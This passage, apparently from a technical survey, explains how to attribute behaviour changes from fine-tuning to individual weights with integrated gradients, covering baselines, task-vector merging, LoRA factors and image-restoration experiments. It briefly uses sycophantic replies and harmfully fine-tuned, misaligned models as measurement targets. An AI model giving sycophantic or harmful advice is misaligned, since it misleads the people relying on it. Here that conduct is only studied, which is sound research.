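f may be close to quadratic on a short path, in which case a single gradient at the midpoint is enough. In the example above, the midpoint is (2.25, 2), where the gradients are 2 and 2.25. Multiplying them by the changes of 0.5 and 2 gives the exact scores of 1 and 4.5. For f = θ₁²θ₂, the midpoint gives 4.5 and 10.125, close to the exact 4.58 and 10.17. The midpoint is therefore a quick first attempt, and anyone can check whether its scores add up to f(θ) − f(θ′).

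The networks on the path from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one also tend to work. Two trained models have linear mode connectivity when the loss along the straight line between them never rises appreciably above its values at the endpoints. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the midpoint between two independently trained networks often has a very high loss, and low-loss lines are common only when the models share their early training or someone has matched up their hidden units. A fine-tuned model shares all of its pretraining with its baseline. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives this long shared history as a reason to expect interpolation to work among fine-tuned models, though not as a guarantee.

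Wang measured the loss on ordinary text at 11 points along the line from each fine-tuned model towards its base model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell steadily, with no barrier, and ended 0.04 to 0.09 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) below its value in the fine-tuned model.

There were exceptions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model that had moved furthest, the loss rose by about 2.68 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of nearly 15. The loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose developers had continued pretraining the general Qwen2.5 base model on code and mathematics respectively. The weights of such models had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with those of the base, compared with more than 0.99 for ordinary chat models.

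These rises may overstate the problem. The tests appear to have interpolated only the main transformer blocks and left the embeddings and output layer at their fine-tuned values. The far end of the path would then combine base-model blocks with fine-tuned outer layers, so it would not be the real base model. An intact Llama-3.2-1B base should not be 2.68 nats worse at ordinary text than its chat version, so at least part of the rise probably comes from this mismatch. The result is still a reason not to move only some of the weights along the path.

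Continued pretraining does not always cause trouble. *Diffract* (2026) compared models that started from the same checkpoint and then trained on different kinds of data, such as mathematics and instructions, mostly for 20 billion tokens. When the shared checkpoint had seen only 20 billion tokens, blends of two such models performed worse than the average of the two. When it had seen 400 billion, the blends performed about as well as the average, and when it had seen 4 trillion they did better, most clearly in the larger models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no significant barrier between models fine-tuned by two very different methods, evolution strategies and reinforcement learning. Both papers blend models trained from the same starting point, rather than blending a starting model with one trained from it, so they support the path from the pretrained model only indirectly.

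A low loss on general text also doesn't guarantee that f changes smoothly. A model can write fluent English all along the path and still start refusing requests abruptly at α = 0.7. Plotting f at ten or so points shows where the change happens and whether the grid needs more points there. If the path does pass through broken networks, a path through any checkpoints saved during fine-tuning may avoid them, but the scores will then depend on the route.

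### Opening a gate

The pretrained baseline is hardest to defend when the model already had an ability but did not use it. Suppose the output is f = g·c, where c is the strength of the ability and g is a gate that controls its effect. In the pretrained model, c = 10 and g = 0, so the output is 0. Fine-tuning raises g to 1 and leaves c unchanged, so the output becomes 10.

With the pretrained model as the baseline, g scores 1 × 10 = 10 and c scores 0. With zero weights as the baseline, both score 5. The first result would badly mislead someone looking for the part of the network that contains the ability, because the ability is in c but only the switch, g, gets a nonzero score.

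But giving c no credit is the right answer to the question in the first premise, because fine-tuning taught the model to open the gate and left c unchanged. The zero baseline would credit fine-tuning with five units of output that are due to pretraining. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how easily readers could confuse "what fine-tuning changed" with "what the behaviour depends on". Deleting c from the fine-tuned model answers the second question, and lowers the output by the full 10.

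Integrated gradients also gives sensible scores when both parameters change. If fine-tuning opens the gate and improves c from 10 to 12, g scores 1 × 11 = 11 and c scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Much of fine-tuning may consist of activating abilities the pretrained model already has. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) froze 18 language models and trained only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0 per cent to 74.6, compared with 74.5 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Because the added vector is the same for every input, only the frozen model can distinguish one input from another. Gröger et al. conclude that the base model already had the capacity for these tasks.

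That conclusion is too strong for some of their own cases. They also trained models on a letter cipher and a lookup table, arbitrary rules that the models could not have learned in pretraining. The constant vectors again did as well as LoRA, because they could store the table. A constant vector's success therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was already there, so Gröger and colleagues also require the improvement to extend to items the model did not see in training.

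The kind of training also matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model generates the text. Where the reasoning model would have produced a different next token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The method then prompts that kind of step by adding a vector to the base model's activations.

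These hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematical performance between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for four models trained on another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing skills, while training on written reasoning adds new ones. The 76 per cent is good evidence for gates, though the hybrid still relies on the reasoning model to decide when to steer. The evidence for new skills is weaker, since a few vectors may have been too simple to reproduce the difference.

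Loos and Eberle found a similar divide. Habits such as always replying in German mostly carried over to the base model along with the cache, but skills such as converting sentences into a formal structure mostly did not. The transfer of habits suggests that fine-tuning had activated something the base model could already do.

Gates also limit what "locating" means. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the constant vectors have about 40,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA update has 9.2 million. Two fine-tuned versions with nearly the same accuracy could therefore have their scores in quite different places, so the scores show only where a particular training run put the change.

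### A delta that contains more than one lesson

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model more than one thing. A model trained to give medical advice may also learn to write shorter paragraphs, address the user politely and stop at the right point. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example replies, changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens more than anything else. The delta between the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters includes all of these changes.

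The scores already filter the delta to some extent, because a weight whose movement has no effect on f gets no credit. But changes in style still get credit when f responds to style. Suppose f is the log-probability of a sycophantic reply, and fine-tuning raises it by 6. If learning the chat format raised the log-probability of every reply by 4, then two thirds of the total has nothing to do with sycophancy.

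A narrower f removes much of this. Subtracting the log-probability of an honest reply to the same prompt, in the same style, leaves a total of 2. Because integrated gradients is linear in f, each weight's score for the difference is its score for the sycophantic reply minus its score for the honest one. The subtraction has to keep the scores' signs, unlike the contrast Xie and colleagues draw between kinds of image damage.

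Another way to narrow f is to contrast inputs. Sun and colleagues do not assume that their two models differ only in the ability under study. They pair each instruction-following prompt with a copy that lacks the instruction. The average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations on the two versions gives a direction, and f measures how closely a model's activation aligns with it. Because the direction comes from the fine-tuned model, if the pretrained model represents instructions differently, f will understate what the pretrained model could already do, and the scores will overstate what fine-tuning contributed.

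A control model can also separate the effect of the training content from the side effects of fine-tuning itself. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a "placebo" on correct medical advice with the same settings as their harmful model, and counted how often each model recommended urgent care in 93 emergencies. The harmful training lowered the rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The placebo training caused no clear change, with an interval from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3.

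*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise compares a harmfully fine-tuned model with the same model trained only on correct advice. One reason it gives is that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often.

A control can serve as the baseline or as a second target, and the two choices give different scores. Suppose again that fine-tuning moves the weights from (2, 1) to (2.5, 3), and that a control run moves them to (2.5, 1), so both runs change θ₁ by the same amount. With the control as the baseline, θ₁ scores 0 and θ₂ scores 2 × 2.5 = 5. We can also score both models from the pretrained weights and subtract. The fine-tuned model's scores are (1, 4.5) and the control's are (0.5, 0), so the difference is (0.5, 4.5). Both methods' scores sum to 5, the difference between the two models' outputs, but with subtraction θ₁'s score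 still includes part of its interaction with θ₂.

The control is arguably a better baseline than the pretrained model for isolating the lesson. The same argument supports it, with "what the harmful examples taught" in place of "what fine-tuning taught". However, the two runs also differ by chance, for example in their random seeds, and any weight that differs for that reason can get a score. Training several controls shows how large such scores tend to be.

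Researchers also need to check that the control lacks the behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained matched controls for nearly all of its harmful datasets, using the same prompts, subject and format but different replies. On average, these controls barely shifted towards misalignment. But one of them, a Ministral model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275 on the paper's scale, while no other exceeded 0.090. Using that model as the baseline would make the total too small.

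### Behaviour that was there before

If the pretrained model already shows the behaviour, f(θ) − f(θ′) is close to zero. This is the correct total, since fine-tuning did not teach the behaviour, but it doesn't help someone find and remove the weights responsible. Running both models on the test prompts before computing any gradients reveals the problem.

Individual scores can be large even when fine-tuning leaves the output unchanged. If fine-tuning moves the weights of f = θ₁θ₂ from (2, 3) to (3, 2), the output is 6 both before and after, but the scores are 2.5 and −2.5. Because the scores sum to zero, percentages of the total are meaningless, and ranking the weights by absolute score would make both look important for a change in output that did not happen.

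The total can also be misleadingly small if f is a probability that was already close to 1. Conversely, if a base model fails a test only because it doesn't recognize the chat format, the total is large but mostly reflects the format. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed replies helps, because the base model doesn't have to produce either of them.

If the behaviour predates fine-tuning, the baseline has to be an earlier checkpoint. If none exists, the remaining option is to set chosen groups of weights to zero and test what the behaviour depends on now.

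### Which checkpoint to start from

"The pretrained model" is ambiguous when training has many stages. A developer might continue pretraining on code, then train on example conversations, then on human preferences, and finally use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each stage leaves a checkpoint that could be the baseline.

Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest measuring the behaviour at every checkpoint and using the one just before the shift as the reference. In their experiments, this is an instruction-tuned model rather than the raw base model. This rule excludes earlier training stages from the explanation and keeps the path short. Their framework also covers changes in prompting, but when only the prompt changes, the parameter delta is zero, so scores for weights cannot explain the change in behaviour.

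The rule relies on a threshold for what counts as a shift, which is 10 percentage points in the example. Four stages that each add 8 points would never trigger it, even though together they make the behaviour 32 points more common. In that case, the baseline should be the checkpoint before the first of those stages.

It can also miss an earlier training stage that a later one depends on. Suppose that in f = g·c, one stage raises c from 0 to 10 while the gate g stays at 0, and the next stage raises g from 0 to 1. The output is 0 until the second stage, so the rule selects the checkpoint between them, and g scores 10. If the path starts before both stages, g and c score 5 each. The checkpoint between the stages is the right baseline for explaining what the model learned in the last stage, while the earlier one is right for explaining what it learned in both stages together. Measuring f at each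 checkpoint does not reveal that c changed during the first stage.

The baseline should therefore be the model as it was before the training being studied. For the effect of preference training, that is the model that entered preference training, and for the effect of everything after pretraining, it is the base model. The path from the base model is longer, so the behavior of f along it needs closer examination.

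### When the base weights are missing

Some developers release the fine-tuned model but not the pretrained one. If they fine-tuned it with LoRA and published the update separately, subtracting the update from the merged weights recovers the pretrained model, apart from rounding. An earlier release from the same line of training can also serve as the baseline. The scores then account for what changed between the two releases, which may be enough.

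An unrelated model of the same size and architecture cannot serve as the baseline, because its hidden units do not correspond to the target's. Comparing the weights helps to confirm that a candidate is related to the target. A cosine similarity above 0.99, which Wang found for every ordinary chat model and its base, would be practically impossible by chance. A low value is less conclusive, since Qwen2.5-Coder has a low similarity to the Qwen2.5 base model despite descending from it.

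If the base model is unavailable but several fine-tuned versions of it are available, their average can replace it. Changes specific to one version shrink in the average, while changes common to all, such as a shared chat format, remain. The scores would then reflect what is distinctive about the target, much as they would with a control model as the baseline.

One could also make a baseline by training the target to drop the behaviour. As with a deliberately broken baseline, the scores would go to whatever weights this second round of training changed. In the gate example, lowering c to 0 removes the behaviour, as closing g does. A baseline made by lowering c would attribute the behaviour entirely to c, even though fine-tuning produced it by changing g.

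## The task-vector origin as the baseline

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the use of fine-tuning deltas as task vectors and showed that simple sums of them change a model's behaviour in useful ways. They edit a pretrained model θ′ with

θ_new = θ′ + λτ

where τ is the task vector and λ is a coefficient that they choose by trying values on held-out data. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the pretrained one, and a negative λ moves the model away from the task.

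In one experiment, GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on toxic comments and the resulting task vector was subtracted from the pretrained model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. Adding the task vectors for two image-classification tasks to a pretrained model produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two models fine-tuned separately.

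Task arithmetic works on deltas, so a delta of zero seems like a natural baseline. Whether it differs from the pretrained baseline depends on the choice of coordinates, the numbers that receive scores.

### When the origin is the pretrained model

Suppose each entry of the delta is a coordinate. Write d for the delta, so that the weights are θ′ + d, and let h(d) = f(θ′ + d) be the measured quantity as a function of d. The path runs from d = 0 to d = Δ, and the score of entry i is

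IGᵢ = (Δᵢ − 0) · ∫₀¹ [∂h(αΔ) / ∂dᵢ] dα

Raising dᵢ by a small amount raises θᵢ by the same amount, because θ′ᵢ is fixed. The slope of h with respect to dᵢ at αΔ is therefore the slope of f with respect to θᵢ at θ′ + αΔ. Substituting this gives

IGᵢ = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ [∂f(θ′ + αΔ) / ∂θᵢ] dα

which is the formula for the pretrained baseline. The scores are identical for every weight and every f, and the case for the pretrained baseline carries over unchanged.

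Rescaling the entries doesn't change the scores either. If each coordinate is the fraction of a weight's change completed so far, it moves by 1 instead of Δᵢ, but its slope is Δᵢ times as large. The task-vector origin gives new scores only when one coordinate covers several weights, as in merged models, or when the weights are not a linear function of the coordinates, as in low-rank adapters.

### One coefficient per task

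Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model without further training. In its simplest form the merged model is θ′ + Σ λₜτₜ, with one coefficient λₜ for each task vector. Letting all the coefficients grow from zero to their final values gives each task a score:

IGₜ = Σᵢ λₜ · τₜᵢ · Gᵢ

Here τₜᵢ is the change that task t makes to weight i, and Gᵢ is the average slope of f with respect to weight i along the same straight line as before, from the pretrained model to the merged one. The attributions still sum to f at the merged model minus f at the pretrained model.

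The weight scores and task scores are the row and column totals of the same table, which has a row for each weight, a column for each task, and λₜτₜᵢGᵢ in each cell. Merging methods can also set coefficients for each layer or even each entry, as *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* (2025) explains. The scores for those coefficients are totals over smaller blocks of the table.

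A row can add up to zero even though its cells are large. Suppose f = θ₁θ₂, the pretrained model is at (2, 1), and we merge two task vectors, (0, 2) and (0, −2), with coefficients of 1. They cancel, so the merged model is the same as the pretrained model and every weight scores zero. The slope with respect to θ₂ is 2, so the first task scores 2 × 2 = +4 and the second scores −4. Adding only the first vector would raise the output from 2 to 6, and adding only the second would lower it to −2. The weight scores are correctly zero because the model didn't change, but the task scores show that two changes offset each other.

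It is partly luck that the task scores match the effects of adding each vector alone. When the vectors cancel completely, the path never leaves the pretrained model, so the scores depend on the slope of f at that point. If f were θ₂² instead, the scores would again be +4 and −4, but adding the first vector alone would raise f from 1 to 9, and adding the second alone would leave it at 1. It is therefore still necessary to check the scores by removing one task from the merge and measuring f again.

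### Weight disentanglement

The scores of several tasks are easiest to interpret when the tasks do not interfere with each other. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, formalized this as weight disentanglement. Suppose tasks A and B have no inputs in common. A network is disentangled with respect to their task vectors if, for every input x that belongs to task A,

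f(x; θ′ + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ′ + λ_Aτ_A)

and the same holds for B with the roles exchanged. On inputs that belong to neither task, the output has to stay at its pretrained value. The equations must hold over a whole range of coefficients, but the output need not change linearly with them.

If that range includes the path to the merged model, changing λ_B has no effect anywhere on the path for an input from task A, so B scores exactly zero. A's score is the entire change in f, which equals the change from adding A's vector alone. If f averages over inputs from both tasks, each task's score is the change in f from adding that task's vector alone, and the scores sum to the total change.

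Even when tasks A and B are disentangled, adding B's task vector can change the scores of individual weights on A's inputs. Suppose that on those inputs f = θ₁ + θ₂, the pretrained weights are (0, 0), and the task vectors are (1, 0) for A and (1, −1) for B. Adding any multiple of B's vector leaves f unchanged, as disentanglement requires. With A's vector alone, the weights score 1 and 0, but in the merged model, at (2, −1), they score 2 and −1. Disentanglement makes the cells in B's column of the table sum to zero, but individual cells can still be nonzero.

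It is also not enough for the task vectors to be perpendicular, as Ilharco and colleagues found they nearly are for most pairs of tasks. For example, if f = θ₁θ₂ and the starting point is (2, 1), adding the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately raises the output by 1 and 2, but adding both raises it by 4. Integrated gradients splits the extra 1 equally between them, so their scores are 1.5 and 2.5. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) criticizes the definition of weight disentanglement for describing the desired outcome without explaining what causes it. The paper proposes a sufficient condition that also makes weight vectors perpendicular, but perpendicular task vectors alone are still not sufficient.

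Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement in real models by how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of the model with only the relevant task vector. For an image classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, the predictions rarely differed near the pretrained weights but differed more often once the coefficients exceeded 1. They found no disentanglement in randomly initialized networks, so it seems to come from pretraining. Their measure only detects changes in the predicted class. A logit can change a lot without changing the prediction, so comparing logits is a better test when the score is a logit.

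They also tested whether task arithmetic works because fine-tuned networks are nearly linear in their weights. If they were linear, gradients at the pretrained model would give the exact scores, and each weight's scores from separate tasks would add up. They replaced the smallest of their three networks with its linear approximation at the pretrained weights and added the same eight task vectors. Average accuracy was 57.1 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the real network. The approximation kept 81.9 per cent of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5 for the real network, so it suffered less interference. But it misses much of the task vectors' effect, which is a reason to integrate along the path.

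Even an exactly linear network can fail to be disentangled. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, show that such a network also needs

Σᵢ τₜᵢ · ∂f(x; θ′)/∂θᵢ = 0

for every input x from any other task. The left-hand side is the first-order score of task t's coefficient, so their condition is that a task must score zero on other tasks' inputs. To approach it without access to those inputs, they fine-tune only the weights to which the pretrained model's output is least sensitive. These turn out to be similar across tasks. In the larger of two image models, deleting the least sensitive 10 per cent of weights, as measured on one task, left accuracy on every task between 94 and 105 per cent of its original value.

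Task vectors can interfere through weights that matter to task A but that A's fine-tuning hardly changed, which makes the interference easy to miss. *PACT* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weights that task B's fine-tuning had changed more than average. In one pair of image tasks, resetting these weights to their pretrained values left accuracy on A almost the same, at 86.61 per cent against 86.49. Shifting them by 30 times B's change cut accuracy to 5.04 per cent, while the same treatment of an equally large set of insensitive weights cut it only to 77.93 per cent.

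A factor of 30 is far larger than any change that merging makes. In the five pairs that Shi and colleagues highlight, restoring the selected weights (less than 2 per cent of the total) in ordinary merged models recovered between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. They conclude that task vectors don't fully record what a task needs. Scores for A's delta alone are also incomplete, because these weights score almost zero. Scoring the merged model on A's inputs can still expose the damage, because B's changes to those weights are part of the merged delta.

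### The two factors of a low-rank adapter

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which writes the update to a frozen matrix W₀ as BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the two factors have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the pretrained one.

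A zero update does not define a unique baseline for the entries of A and B, because the update is zero whenever B is zero, whatever A is. This is a problem for scoring those entries, which would otherwise be appealing because they are the numbers that training changed and there are few of them.

A scalar example shows how much this matters. Let f be the frozen weight plus the update b·a, with final values a = 2 and b = 3. Every starting point in the table gives the same pretrained model, and fine-tuning raises f by 6.

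| Starting values (a, b) | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Both zero (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Usual initialization (0.5, 0) | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Other factor at zero (0, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| a already at its final value (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| a at minus its final value (−2, 0) | 6 | 0 |

With the usual initialization, a changes by 1.5 while b averages 1.5, so a's attribution is 2.25, and b changes by 3 while a averages 1.25, so b's attribution is 3.75. Which factor starts at zero is only a convention. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes B as the usual choice, and *HRP* (2025) treats both versions as forms of the same scheme.

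The initialization used in training is the best-justified baseline for the factors, but its random values affect the scores. Starting both factors at zero removes the randomness, but the two factors then always receive equal totals, for the same reason that the layers of a bias-free network do with a zero baseline.

Scores on the merged matrix W₀ + BA do not depend on which factors B and A are chosen for a given product, because the matrix is the same for all of them. The baseline is again the pretrained matrix W₀, and the path is W₀ + αBA, where BA includes any fixed constant by which LoRA multiplies the update. This requires computing 16.8 million scores, compared with 65,536 for the factors.

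The merged path is straight only if the software blends the product. Suppose instead that it blends the factors, moving A from its initial value A₀ and B from zero. At fraction α the merged matrix is

W₀ + αBA₀ + α²B(A − A₀)

This is a straight line if A starts at zero, since only the α² term remains. The matrix then moves faster as α grows, but it follows the same route as at constant speed, so the weight scores are the same. The path is also straight if A stays frozen during training, a variant that *HRP* mentions, and more generally if BA₀ is a multiple of BA. Otherwise the path bends. For example, if b goes from 0 to 1 while A goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the two entries of the update are α and α². If f is the product of those entries, they score ⅓ and ⅔ on this curve, but ½ each on the straight line.

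### Using gradient scores to merge models

The main practical use of gradient scores on deltas so far is model merging. When task vectors conflict, a common remedy is to drop part of each one, and the scores can help choose which parts. These methods use different reference points, though their descriptions do not always make this obvious.

Kong, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Activated Parameter Locating via Causal Intervention for Model Merging*, run the fine-tuned model on a few examples, then replace one part of it with the pretrained values and run it again. The fall in the probability of the correct answer measures how much that part matters. This is resetting with the pretrained model as the reference point. If the whole model is reset, the fall equals the total that integrated gradients would divide among the weights.

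Resetting every part in turn is slow, so they also offer a gradient version, which scores a layer l as

|Σ Δᵢ · ∂L(θ′)/∂θᵢ|, summed over the weights in l

where L is the loss on the few examples. This is a first-order score at the pretrained end of the path, without its sign. It estimates the effect of grafting the layer into the pretrained model, whereas the slower version resets the layer in the fine-tuned model. The two agree if the loss is linear between the models, which is what Kong and colleagues assume in their derivation.

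They compared the versions on six language tasks with Llama-2-chat-7B. Average accuracy after dropping parts of the deltas was 80.03 per cent with resetting by layer and 79.91 per cent with gradients. The versions differed more on individual tasks. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.27 per cent with resetting by layer and 80.28 per cent with gradients.

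The benefit for merging was small. Plain task arithmetic averaged 70.15 per cent on the six tasks, dropping entries at random raised this to 70.42, and using the scores to guide the dropping raised it to 70.63. Weighting whole models by their importance helped far more, raising the average to 75.57 before any dropping. The scores set only how many entries each layer loses, and the method still drops entries at random within the layer, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method can locate individual weights.

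Gradients at the pretrained model have another limitation. *Model Merging* (2026) proves that after one epoch of gradient descent, a task vector is exactly the negative gradient times a constant, and that this remains approximately true for longer fine-tuning. If Δᵢ = −ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at the start and η is the constant, the first-order score on the same loss is

Δᵢ · gᵢ = −Δᵢ²/η

Ranking the weights by this score gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their change, so the gradient adds no information. It can add some if it comes from different data or if the fine-tuning was long. Kong and colleagues found that dropping the smallest changes worked worse than their method, so the two rankings evidently differed for their deltas.

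*Sens-Merging* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses zero as the reference point instead. It multiplies each fine-tuned weight, rather than its change, by its gradient in the fine-tuned model to estimate the effect of setting the weight to zero. It then uses each layer's total to scale that layer's delta. In the two-weight network that fine-tuning moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), both weights score 6, although θ₁ did not change. The method may therefore enlarge a layer's delta because the layer's pretrained weights are important.

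With Llama-2-7B models, the method still raised plain task arithmetic's average score on seven tests from 29.03 to 34.78, but it improved two stronger merging methods by less than half a point each. The scale factors also depend on how much the models' outputs differ on each other's tasks, so the gain is not clear evidence for using zero as the reference point.

More recent methods keep the delta in the score. TATR, a 2025 method from Shi and colleagues, multiplies task vectors by gradients to measure how much the task vectors conflict. Sun and colleagues also use their patching scores to guide merging.

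### Moving the origin

A task vector is the difference between two models' parameters, so it can be added to a starting model other than its original one. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, subtracted the Llama 3 base model from its instruction-tuned version and added the result to the newer Llama 3.1 base. At 70 billion parameters, the resulting model reached about 95 per cent of the performance of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. At 8 billion, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 32.3 to 72.3 per cent, about level with the official model's 71.5, but the score on a hard mathematics test was 28.9 per cent, compared with the official model's 49.7.

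A zero delta now means the Llama 3.1 base, so scores computed from the old base no longer apply. For example, if f = θ₁θ₂, the task vector (0, 2) scores 4 from a base of (2, 1) and 6 from a base of (3, 1).

The transfer can also fail. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) finds that adding task vectors directly to a differently pretrained model hardly improves it. The paper's method masks entries of the vector according to the sign of the gradient at the new model, so that the update fits the new model's loss. This amounts to using the signs of first-order scores at the new origin. With several tasks, merging the vectors before masking worked best, because entries that look harmful separately can complement each other.

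The average of several fine-tuned models can also serve as the origin, even when the base model is available. Suppose fine-tuning from (2, 1) produces one model at (3, 3) and another at (3, 1), so the average is (3, 2). For the first model, the pretrained baseline gives θ₁ and θ₂ scores of 2 and 5, while the average gives them 0 and 3. θ₁ scores 0 against the average because both models changed it by the same amount.

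Deltas from the average always sum to zero, so adding them all with equal coefficients gives the average again. Every weight then scores zero, as in the merged model whose two tasks scored +4 and −4. In this case, only separate scores for each task coefficient can be informative.

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) adds the average of several models trained for one task to its list of candidates, moves each candidate towards or away from the pretrained weights, and keeps the model with the best validation accuracy. This search needs no gradients and attributes nothing to individual weights, but integrated gradients along the line from the pretrained model to the average could score what the models have in common.

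To use the average of several LoRA models as the baseline, one has to multiply out each model's update first and then average the results. Averaging the factors A and B instead can give a badly wrong baseline. For example, two adapters with (a, b) equal to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both produce an update of 1, but their mean factors are (0, 0), which produce no update. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) centres the rows of A and the columns of B on their means across tasks before compressing them. This is harmless there because the method stores the means and uses them to rebuild each model.

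## Tests on image-restoration networks

Image restoration, the repair of damaged pictures, is convenient for testing a baseline because researchers can add a known amount of blur or noise to a clean picture, run a network on the result and compare its output with the original. Xie and colleagues did this in 2021 when they argued for starting the path at a network that lacks one ability. Feng and colleagues built on their method in September 2026.

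### Finding the filters that remove blur

Xie and colleagues studied blind super-resolution, in which a network enlarges a small picture with no information about whether the picture is also blurry or noisy. Many systems had a separate branch to identify the damage, but a plain network without that branch did about as well. Xie and colleagues wanted to know how the plain network handled blur and noise differently.

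The baseline is a network trained only to enlarge clean pictures. The target is the same network after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, with blur added to half of the pictures and noise added independently to half. The baseline is therefore a pretrained model in the sense of the earlier sections. The measured quantity f is the squared error between the network's output and the clean original.

Each filter is a block of 3 × 3 weights, and its score is the sum of the nine weights' absolute scores along a 100-step path. Filters are ranked for deblurring by their score on blurry pictures minus their score on noisy versions of the same pictures, and for denoising by the reverse difference.

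With the subtraction, resetting the top 1 per cent of deblurring filters stopped the network from deblurring but not from removing noise. Without it, the network lost both abilities.

To test the ranking, Xie and colleagues reset 1 per cent of the filters and measured how far the output moved from that of the intact target. They compared the differences between neighbouring pixels, which reduces the influence of overall brightness. They also tested three other ways to choose the filters: an input-path variant adapted from Leino and colleagues' internal influence, which changes the picture instead of the weights; the size of the weight change; and random selection. In their *Supplementary File for Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a simpler nine-layer network. The table gives the change in output,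 in units of 10⁻³, on a small standard set of test pictures.

| How the 1% of filters were chosen | SRResNet, blurry | SRResNet, noisy | Nine-layer network, blurry | Nine-layer network, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over weights | 6.68 | 6.62 | 6.42 | 1.78 |
| Input-path variant | 4.31 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Size of weight change | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

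Integrated gradients over weights ranks first in every column. The input-path variant ranks second in SRResNet, but in the nine-layer network it does no better than ranking filters by the size of their change. Resetting 5 per cent of SRResNet's filters instead of 1 per cent raised the figure for blurry pictures only from 6.68 to 7.53, so the first 1 per cent accounted for most of the effect.

These numbers measure how much the output changed, not how much worse it became, so a reset that left strange patterns in the picture would score as well as one that brought back the blur. The example pictures do show the blur returning, but error against the clean original would have been a better measure.

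### Retraining the chosen filters

In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues started from the baseline network and trained only 1 per cent of its filters on damaged pictures, keeping the rest fixed. If the scores had found the right filters, training those should help more than training others.

The results are in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how close a picture is to the clean original. Higher is better, and a gain of 1 decibel means about a fifth less squared error.

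| Filters retrained | Deblurring | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.20 | 26.71 |
| 1%, by integrated gradients over weights | 28.05 | 25.79 |
| 1%, random | 27.03 | 25.53 |
| 1%, by size of weight change | 26.76 | 25.45 |
| 1%, by the input-path variant | 26.47 | 25.47 |

Retraining only the highest-scoring filters closed nearly half of the gap between retraining random filters and full retraining for deblurring, and less than a quarter for denoising. Retraining the filters that had changed most did slightly worse than retraining random ones on both tasks. Xie and colleagues suspect that the positions of these filters hinder retraining, but leave the question open.

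The positions are only partly specific to one kind of damage. Training the denoising filters to remove blur gave 27.46 decibels, which Xie and colleagues describe as close to random selection. That is still 0.42 decibels above random selection, compared with a gain of 1.02 for the deblurring filters, so some of the benefit seems to come from filters that are useful for both tasks.

### Why size of change is a poor guide

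Ranking weights by size of change leaves out the average slope along the path. Suppose one weight moves by 0.1 where the slope averages 0.01, and another moves by 0.02 where it averages 2. The first moved five times as far but contributed only 0.001 to the change in f, while the second contributed 0.04.

Training does not prevent such mismatches. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. A weight with small but steady gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients.

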